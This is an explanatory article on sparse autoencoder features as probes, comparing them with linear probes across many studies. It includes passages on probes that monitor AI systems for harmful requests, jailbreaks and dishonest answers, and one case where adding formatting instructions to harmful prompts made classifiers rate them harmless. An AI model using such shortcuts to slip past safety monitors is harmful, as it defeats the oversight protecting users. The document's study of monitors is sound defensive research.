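# Sparse autoencoder features as probes, and what they show about reinforcement learning

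## What sparse autoencoder features and probes are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each entry is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept, such as French text or a bug in code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, train SAEs mostly on language models, where the lists can have millions of entries. A feature that is non-zero when some concept is present, and zero otherwise, can serve as a probe, a readout of what the larger network represents. Some researchers use SAEs to study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. They have looked for features that track rewards or expected rewards, and for the effects of reward-based training, in language models, game-playing agents,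 robot controllers and the models that supply the rewards.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads the vector through a linear projection, computes an output, and adds that output back to the vector. This running total, called the residual stream, is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

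Concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space this vector belongs to. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Reading the vector one coordinate at a time reveals little, because the individual coordinates have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior.

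A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can get around this limit, using a tiny network trained to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so a reading along one picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference is manageable when concepts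 are rare, because they seldom occur together and a non-linear step can filter out small amounts of interference. The paper calls it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

Two rare concepts on a single line, one on the positive half and one on the negative half, show why the step has to be non-linear. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, reads off the positive concept, and a mirrored ReLU reads off the other. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two concepts in one dimension, the error of the ReLU readout approaches zero as the concepts become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

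### The autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing in advance what the concepts are. Given an activation vector x with n entries, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder (the line for f) multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function σ. The result f has M entries, the features, none of them negative. M is the width of the SAE, usually many times n. The decoder (the line for x̂) then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. There is one column per feature; it is that feature's direction in activation space, and the feature's value is the weight it gets in the sum. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

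‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The left term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features are switched on or take larger values, and λ sets its weight. The loss does not use human labels. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a fixed method and width, a sparser code is normally less faithful. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of features that are non-zero on a token.

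In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Roughly 65% of the largest SAE's features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. More recent SAEs are often narrower and come in sets. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, with widths from about 32,000 to 128,000 features and either 50 or 100 active features per token. For Qwen3-8B, each SAE turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into a list of about 64,000, with at most 100 non-zero entries.

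SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes negative values and adds a penalty on the sum of the feature values (the L1 penalty), which pushes weak features to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes values below it and leaves the rest unchanged, and it directly penalizes the number of active features.

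These choices matter when a feature is used as a measurement. The L1 penalty shrinks every active feature, even those that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for preferring TopK. But under TopK, a feature can be zero on a token just because k others were larger. Reading the values before the cut-off avoids this, and Gao and colleagues did so when they used features as probes.

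In this literature, "feature" can mean either a concept that the model actually represents or an entry in an SAE's list. Shi and colleagues call the entries "latents" to keep the two meanings apart, since researchers still have to establish whether an entry matches one of the model's own concepts.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without descriptions. There are millions of them, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use automated interpretation. They collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and ask a capable language model to describe briefly what the passages have in common.

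A language model can also grade the result. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate passages against a proposed description on a scale from 0 (irrelevant throughout) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the text on which the feature fires). This checks only whether the concept is present where the feature fires, so a feature can score high even if it misses the concept in many other passages.

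Descriptions also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers all of those cases and gets a high score under an earlier scoring method, even though it wrongly predicts that the feature fires on every other "stop". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats a label as a hypothesis. It considers the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, stronger if the label predicts where the feature fires on new texts, and stronger still if those texts include near misses chosen to expose errors in the label.

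### Linear probes and AUC

The older way to find out whether a model represents something starts from the concept. A researcher collects texts with and without the property of interest, runs the model on each, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is linear it is a linear probe. The common choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight vector w and a constant b and outputs the probability

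p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A probe for a quantity with many values, such as a price or a position on a board, uses linear regression. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to work in 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying a network's individual layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak of this work to 2016–2019.

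The usual score for a yes/no probe is the AUC (area under the ROC curve). It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no, which makes probes easy to compare, but it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives. If 100 of 100,000 texts are positive, it correctly flags 90 texts and wrongly flags 4,995.

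A good probe shows that information is linearly readable, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks, which have not been trained to use them. The probe may also combine features that the model represents separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A linear probe on the sum of the two can appear to detect red triangles, even though the model has no separate direction for that concept.

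### Three ways to use a feature as a probe

The simplest way to use sparse autoencoder features as probes is to treat a single feature as a detector. The researcher picks a feature, perhaps because its description mentions the right concept, and classifies a text as positive when the feature's value exceeds some cut-off. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), for example, detects whether a question is answerable using one feature's value with a fitted slope and intercept. Fitting those two numbers and testing the detector require labelled examples, but in principle the researcher can choose the feature from its description alone, which is attractive when positive examples are scarce or do not exist yet.

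The second option is to train a small classifier on several features. This classifier is called an SAE probe, or a k-sparse probe when it uses k selected features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 16 or 128 features from SAEs that had up to a million, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) settled on about 1,000. Like a linear probe, an SAE probe needs a labelled training set. It uses the labels both to choose the features (usually those whose average activations differ most between the classes) and to weight them.

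In the remaining approach, the researcher starts from a quantity computed outside the model and searches all the SAE's features for the one that tracks it best. Gao and colleagues did something similar with ordinary labels. To test whether the SAE had found the concepts they expected, they fitted a one-feature logistic probe on every feature for each of 61 yes/no tasks and recorded the best one for each task. In reinforcement learning work, the target is more often a number from an algorithm or a simulator, so no human has to label anything, but the researcher needs a value for every input.

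A search over so many features will always find some correlation by chance. If M independent features are unrelated to the target, the largest correlation between any of them and the target over n examples is still roughly √(2 ln M / n). With 65,000 features, this is about 0.47 for 100 examples and 0.15 for 1,000. A correlation found by search must therefore be confirmed on examples not used in the search. Lamsiyah and colleagues apply a similar standard to predictive claims in general. They treat a correlation on the training data as weak evidence and a result on held-out data against a relevant baseline as moderate evidence. Strong evidence requires equal supervision for the method and the baseline, and checks for confounding and leakage.

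### Reinforcement learning, and four things called its features

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, then receives a reward (a number) and enters a new state. The policy, nowadays usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards normally count for less, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. The Q-value of an action in a state is the sum of discounted rewards expected if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads only to a reward of 10 two steps later has a Q-value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Many algorithms learn Q-values from the temporal difference error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value predicted for the next state, minus the Q-value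 originally predicted.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward can come from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers in which a human rater has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers instead, for example by checking the final answer to a math problem or running the model's code against tests.

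"Reinforcement learning features" can accordingly mean four rather different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the rest.

- *Learning from rewards in a prompt.* A researcher writes out a series of choices and their rewards as text, and a language model makes better choices as the series goes on, although its weights never change. A feature of interest here would follow a Q-value or a temporal difference error that the researcher computes separately from the same series.
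- *The inner states of a trained agent.* Here reinforcement learning has shaped the weights of the network under study, for instance one that plays a game or moves a robot arm. The simulator knows the true position of everything, which gives a ready supply of quantities to compare features with.
- *The contents of a reward model.* Its own training is mostly ordinary supervised learning on human preferences. The interest lies in which features push the score up or down, and whether they are ones that the developers would endorse.
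- *Changes that reinforcement learning makes to a language model.* The evidence has to come from a comparison of the model before and after, since the features of the finished model alone cannot show which of them the training produced. Crosscoders, SAEs that cover two models at once, exist for such comparisons.

All of these differ from a feature that fires on text *about* reinforcement learning. A language model's training data includes many textbooks, so a feature labelled "reward functions" may only detect the topic. Discussing the deception features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

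### Why features might make better probes, and why they might not

The case for SAE probes is largely that they should overfit less than linear probes on raw activations. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights. With only 100 labelled texts, a classifier of that size can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit on the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe will work on new texts, which depends heavily on how its weights are constrained. A probe on 16 SAE features has only 17 numbers to fit (16 weights and a bias), and if the SAE has already sorted the activations into concepts, those features should be meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that this advantage would matter most when there are few examples, the classes are very unequal, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data.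 A person can also read the labels of the 16 features to see what the probe relies on.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because choosing the 16 features from 64,000 candidates with the same 100 labels can itself cause overfitting. The SAE also can't add information about a concept, because it computes its features from x alone. An SAE probe can therefore do better only by making the information already in x easier to learn from few examples.

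An SAE can lose information, and the usual quality scores may understate the loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance of the activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, produced by a few enormous activation values that can be largely independent of what the text says. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If a direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w).

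SAE features need not match the concepts a researcher cares about, because the SAE is trained without being given those concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in the model Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at best 1) of 0.81. Yet it did not activate on the token "short". Another feature, specific to the word "short", had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction and activated instead. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, and the reconstruction is just as good. They reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known concepts by letting one concept occur only when another did, and they detected it in every language-model SAE they examined. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence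 that a concept is absent. On the first-letter task as a whole, linear probes on the raw activations did better than the best-matching single feature from any of the SAEs they tested.

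## Feature probes compared with ordinary probes on labelled data

The first-letter task compares single features with linear probes on one simple property of a token. To learn whether features make better probes in general, researchers have to train both kinds of probe on the same labelled texts, for many tasks, and test them on new texts. Two early studies reported gains for features, but a much larger one with stronger baselines found no gain on average. Part of the disagreement comes from how each probe combines the tokens of a text.

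### The k-sparse procedure

Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes in five steps, and several other studies use close variants.

1. Run the language model on every training text and record the activation vector at one layer, on the last token. By then the model has read the whole text.
2. Pass each vector through the SAE's encoder to get M feature values per text.
3. For each feature i, take the mean over the positive texts, μᵢ⁺, and the mean over the negative texts, μᵢ⁻, and compute dᵢ = |μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻|.
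4. Keep the k features with the largest dᵢ.
5. Fit a logistic regression on those k values, with a penalty on the size of the weights.

The last step looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σⱼ [yⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)] + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here yⱼ is 1 if text j is positive and 0 if it is negative, and pⱼ is the probe's predicted probability that it is positive. The penalty on absolute values (L1) tends to set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Linear probes on raw activations more often use a penalty on squared weights (L2), which shrinks all the weights without setting any to exactly zero. The researcher tries several values of λ, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation texts not used for fitting, and reports the AUC on a separate test set.

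In an invented example, the task is to tell whether a text mentions an illness. The SAE has only four features, with these values on the last token of six training texts.

| Text | Illness mentioned | "illness" | "sentence ending" | "hospitals" | "sport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ward is full of measles cases! | yes | 3 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| My son has the flu. | yes | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| she says it's just a cold | yes | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
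| Dinner is at eight! | no | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| We painted the fence. | no | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| they won the cup final | no | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mean of "yes" texts | | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of "no" texts | | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Absolute difference | | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

With k = 2, the procedure keeps the features "sentence ending" and "illness". For λ = 0.6, the best fit gives "illness" a weight of about 2, "sentence ending" a weight of exactly 0, and a constant of about −1.6. The probe then gives the text about a cold a probability of 0.60 and the text about the fence 0.17, and it ranks all six texts correctly.

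With k = 1, the procedure keeps only "sentence ending", which ranks 7 of the 9 possible pairs correctly (an AUC of 0.78), and discards the feature that would have ranked all 9 correctly. It selects "sentence ending" because that feature's values are large, even though they overlap heavily between the two classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out this weakness and suggest normalising by each feature's mean activation. In the example, normalising moves "sentence ending" to last place, with a score of 0.4 compared with 2 for each of the others, but it also ties "illness" with two features that fired on a single text. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues found that normalising helps when k is below 32 and that the plain difference is good enough for larger k.

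### Two early results in favour of features

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Anthropic, October 2024) reported an early positive result. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data included several other synthetic sets and one labelled "human". The classifiers used the middle layer of either an 18-layer model or Claude 3 Sonnet, where the SAE had a million features. The SAEs' training data included extra biology text to give them finer biological features.

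The team used max-pooling to turn a whole prompt into one list of features, taking each feature's highest value over all the tokens. On the smaller model, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On Claude 3 Sonnet, they did best on the synthetic sets, while raw activations did slightly better on the human set. Features showed the clearest advantage on a synthetic set the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in schemes such as base64. The classifier trained on features had an AUC of 0.96 on that set, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on raw activations.

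Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat these findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They considered raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters more than interpreting the classifier. On the human set, using the last token worked better than max-pooling. They suspected that max-pooling overfits to synthetic data because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

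The synthetic prompts also contained a shortcut. A feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headers, fired mostly on harmless prompts, and the classifier on features learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. When the team added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, using three different endings for each, this classifier and the one on raw activations both rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. Both classifiers had therefore learned the same shortcut, and the feature just made it easier to find.

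Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. It performed about as well as the classifiers on features and on raw activations, which complicates the idea that the features had isolated the concept. They did not pursue this result, but suggested that the L1 penalty shrinks feature values and so leaves part of every feature in the residual.

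Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* and dropped feature selection. They used three versions of Google's Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B-IT) and Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for these models. For each text, they summed each feature over all tokens, then set sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. They fitted a logistic regression on all of these values, up to about 131,000 per text. Their tasks included detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The baselines were a word-count method and a linear probe on the last token's activations.

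In detecting toxicity in several languages, the full binary list reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data. The last-token probe reached 0.80 to 0.85, and a small set of features chosen by mean difference reached 0.75 to 0.80. F1 fell by 15–20% when classifiers trained on English text were tested on other languages. When Gallifant and colleagues averaged over languages, layers and models, the small sets had a higher mean F1 than the full list and varied less, though the full list still had the best individual scores.

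The gain in this study did not come from having few weights, which is the theoretical appeal of SAE probes, because a classifier on 131,000 features has many more weights than one on raw activations. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it used only the last token, while the features came from every token in the text. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of using features instead of raw activations from the effect of using the whole text instead of its last token. The binary list also carries some information about length, because the features are summed over the text and a longer text has more chances to push a feature's total above 1.

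### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to give feature probes and ordinary probes equal care. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, some of them hard. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place name belongs to Manhattan, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and each test set had at least 100 examples, with an average of 1,945. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the baselines did best on average, and all probes used only the last token.

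The baselines were five classifiers on raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty;
- logistic regression on the few directions along which the activations vary most (PCA regression);
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network.

Each ordinary probing method had ten settings to choose from. For the SAE probes, the team first searched for good configurations. SAE width hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes, as did a larger k. The team settled on the least sparse SAE at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million features), with k = 16 for readable probes and k = 128 for performance. They made this choice using test results, which they acknowledge is a slight leak. If anything, this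 should have helped the SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates, picked again by validation AUC, and recorded the new test AUC. The difference between the two test AUCs is the benefit of SAE probes. They call this design a "quiver of arrows", with each method an arrow. Many studies would instead count how often an SAE probe has the highest test AUC, but anyone who tries enough variants and keeps the best test score will find some wins by luck.

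Adding SAE probes to the candidates can lower performance, because validation scores are noisy. Suppose a linear probe has a true AUC of 0.90 and an SAE probe 0.88, and each validation score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A practitioner who picks the probe with the higher validation score will choose the SAE probe about 24% of the time, and lose 0.02 of AUC each time.

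In the February 2025 preprint, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Including several SAE probes at once gives noise more chances to affect the choice, so the team also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline. The SAE probes still did worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different public collection, SAE probes again brought no significant gain, although they did much better on a few tasks. The overall conclusion is the same in the abstract of the version published at ICML in July 2025.

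The lead authors had hoped for a different result, having argued in a post after a two-week research sprint that probing was a real use for SAEs. They later added a note calling their new results "substantially more negative". In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels recall that SAE probes had seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets because they had picked the highest test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer tell reliably which method would do better.

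The slight loss from using SAE probes under these conditions is unsurprising, because an ordinary linear probe needs little help with a thousand balanced examples. It also needs little help with many targets in reinforcement learning, where labels are plentiful. Researchers had hoped SAE probes would help under harder conditions.

### Scarce, unequal, noisy and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested scarce data using 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. They tested class imbalance by varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both the training and test sets. Adding SAE probes to the candidates did not improve the average test AUC at any setting in either test, even though the selection procedure often picked them, on up to 40 datasets at some settings.

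For the smallest training sets, these picks mean little because they reflect a tie-breaking rule. With three examples or fewer, the team had none to hold out, so it chose the method with the highest AUC on the training examples. Many methods had perfect scores, and the team broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. The test AUC is still a fair record of how the SAE probe performed.

To test the effect of label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels. This made the validation labels wrong too, so they could not be used to choose a method. The team instead compared ordinary logistic regression directly with one SAE probe (16,000 features, k = 128). The SAE probe outperformed logistic regression on a fair number of individual datasets but, contrary to the team's expectations, not on average, and it had particular trouble at high noise levels.

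The fourth condition was covariate shift, in which the test texts differ systematically from the training texts while the question stays the same. The team used eight such tasks. Three used translated test texts, three changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used deliberately difficult versions of standard language tests. They again compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, and the SAE probe often generalised worse.

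### The "living room" feature

A feature that works well on English text can fail on translations. In one task, the probe has to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". It trains on English, and the shifted test texts are French translations. The SAE has a feature that seems to fit the task, with the automatic label "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". This one feature has an AUC of 0.99 on the English test texts but only 0.64 on the French ones.

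Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. A probe on eight features might rely on some that match the training texts by coincidence and are misleading on other texts, or the right feature might itself work poorly on other texts. To test the first explanation, they had one language model label the eight features and another, OpenAI's o1, rank them by relevance, and then dropped the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question, but did not help on a third task, about politicians. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The ranking was also imperfect, since the feature that o1 placed last for "living room", which was labelled as relating to laboratory equipment, had a slightly higher AUC on the French texts than the living-room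 feature.

The remaining possibility was the feature itself, so the team translated "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the feature fired. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The feature detects an English expression, which its label doesn't indicate.

This seems to conflict with the better results that Bricken and colleagues obtained on translated prompts. But their classifier could use every feature that fired anywhere in a prompt, and some features may respond to a concept in several languages even if others are specific to English. Their SAE also had extra training on the subject. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on which features a particular SAE has learned.

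On the other tasks, some feature labels were plainly wrong. For each dataset, the team tested 128 promising features one at a time and had a language model describe the best one. The best feature for basketball players had an AUC of 0.943 and a fitting label about basketball teams and players. The best feature for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for an Italy detector would have missed it. The team also used individual features to find errors in two of the datasets, then found that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

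### Pooling over tokens

All of these probes read the last token, whereas the positive results from Bricken and colleagues depended on pooling over the whole prompt. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled their baseline, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this made the baseline weak. A high feature value somewhere in a text can mean that a concept occurs there. A coordinate of the residual stream has no such meaning, and the result of max-pooling depends on the choice of axes. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a maximum of (1, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees preserves the information but turns the tokens into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose maximum is (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the original maximum would instead give (0, 1.41).

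A better baseline learns which tokens to read. The attention-pooled probe has two learned vectors, q and v, each as long as an activation vector. For a text with activations x₁, …, x_T, its score is

s = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σᵤ exp(xᵤ · q)

The vector v acts as an ordinary linear probe on each token. The vector q determines each token's weight aₜ, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens for which x · q is 0, 0 and 3, and x · v is −1, −1 and 2. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the score is about 1.7, whereas a plain average of the three x · v values would be 0.

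Kantamneni and colleagues then compared how often SAE probes beat the baselines with and without pooling across tokens. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes (with k = 128) could use max-pooling and the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use attention pooling and validation scores determined whether each side used its pooled or last-token version.

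The paper's text gives 60 datasets for this test, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The rise and fall in the SAE probes' results thus comes from a handful of datasets. A few rows of that table show how varied the results were.

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
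| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Medical text is about digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

The SAE column reports the best test score of six variants, which favours the SAE probes. Even so, most of their apparent advantage on the first two tasks came from reading more than one token. On the medical task, the SAE probe still scored higher.

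This explains much of the early enthusiasm, but it does not fully explain the results of Gallifant and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binary features, with the same threshold of 1, and found that they made the probes worse. However, they used 128 features instead of the whole dictionary, and they took the maximum over tokens before applying the threshold, whereas Gallifant and colleagues took the sum. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both studies examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. Settling this would require running both methods on the same model, data, features and classifier. How the features themselves are pooled may matter less. In *AbsTopK* (2025), which applied the k-sparse procedure to 35 tasks with 4,000 training examples each, averaging over tokens worked slightly better than taking the maximum.

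### One layer for every task

A commenter on Kantamneni and colleagues' post raised a different objection, that probes on an SAE might do worse than the baselines even if the SAE recovered every feature the model represents at a layer, with no reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for all tasks, the one where the baselines did best on average. For some tasks, the model may represent the concept directly at another layer, or at none. A dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector, can still get a decent result by adding up many weak signals, and some of the baselines can also combine them non-linearly, whereas a k-sparse probe can use only k features. The same problem arises if the concept is present at the layer but consists of many simpler features.

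The effect could be large. Suppose there are 300 independent features, each with class means only 0.2 standard deviations apart and normally distributed values within each class. The best linear combination of m such features has an AUC of Φ(0.2 √(m/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sparse probe would then reach an AUC of 0.71 with 16 features or 0.95 with 128, compared with 0.99 for a probe that uses all 300, even if the SAE had no errors.

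The commenter proposed letting every method choose among several layers. Someone replied that this was a "fair point" and that a fixed layer could favour the dense probes somewhat, but that they would be surprised if it made a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues concede in the paper that even perfect features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

The objection weakens the inference from poor probing results to poor features, but it does not make SAE probes more useful in practice. Someone who has labels and needs a detector cares about its accuracy, whether its failures come from the SAE or from the limit on k. The commenter thought the results should matter less to people who use SAEs to discover things they did not know to look for. Someone who replied agreed, but saw the results as a setback for the hope that SAEs would be broadly useful, and suggested that the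 features might follow the model's own categories instead of the ones people want to detect.

### Newer autoencoders and fewer positive examples

Better SAEs might still change the outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer design, the MF-SAE, beat the available baseline SAEs on the probing tasks of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, at both layers and both sparsity levels tested. On the 113 datasets, it improved on them only marginally. An SAE that does better on a small set of probing tasks may therefore do only slightly better on a broader one.

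The 2025 study also did not cover a case that matters for monitoring AI systems, in which a developer looking for rare misbehaviour might have three examples of it and thousands of ordinary ones. The study's scarce-data test reduced both classes together, and its most unequal training sets still had 5% of examples in the smaller class. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested linear, SAE, attention and similarity-based probes under this more extreme imbalance. They used 1,750 negative examples for detecting spam with Gemma-2-9B, and 340 negative examples for detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

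With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. These averages combine different kinds of probe, so they measure the value of extra negatives, not of SAE features. The SAE probes used 1,024 features each, and on Gemma an SAE with 262,000 features did worse than one with 16,000, in line with the earlier finding that width does not help. The k-sparse procedure is especially difficult to use with so few positives. With one positive text, the mean of the positive class is that text's feature values, so any strong feature unrelated to misbehaviour, such as one for the text's topic, may be selected as one of the k.

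## Detecting harmful requests and finding flaws in datasets

A probe that monitors a language model for harmful requests must also work on requests unlike its training examples, because users keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests. Several studies have tested SAE features on this problem or similar ones. Feature probes mostly did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar data, with one partial exception. The features were more useful for finding flaws in the datasets.

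### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of probes that detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. They counted a request as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected SAE probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses only a few features should be less likely to pick up patterns that match the labels by chance.

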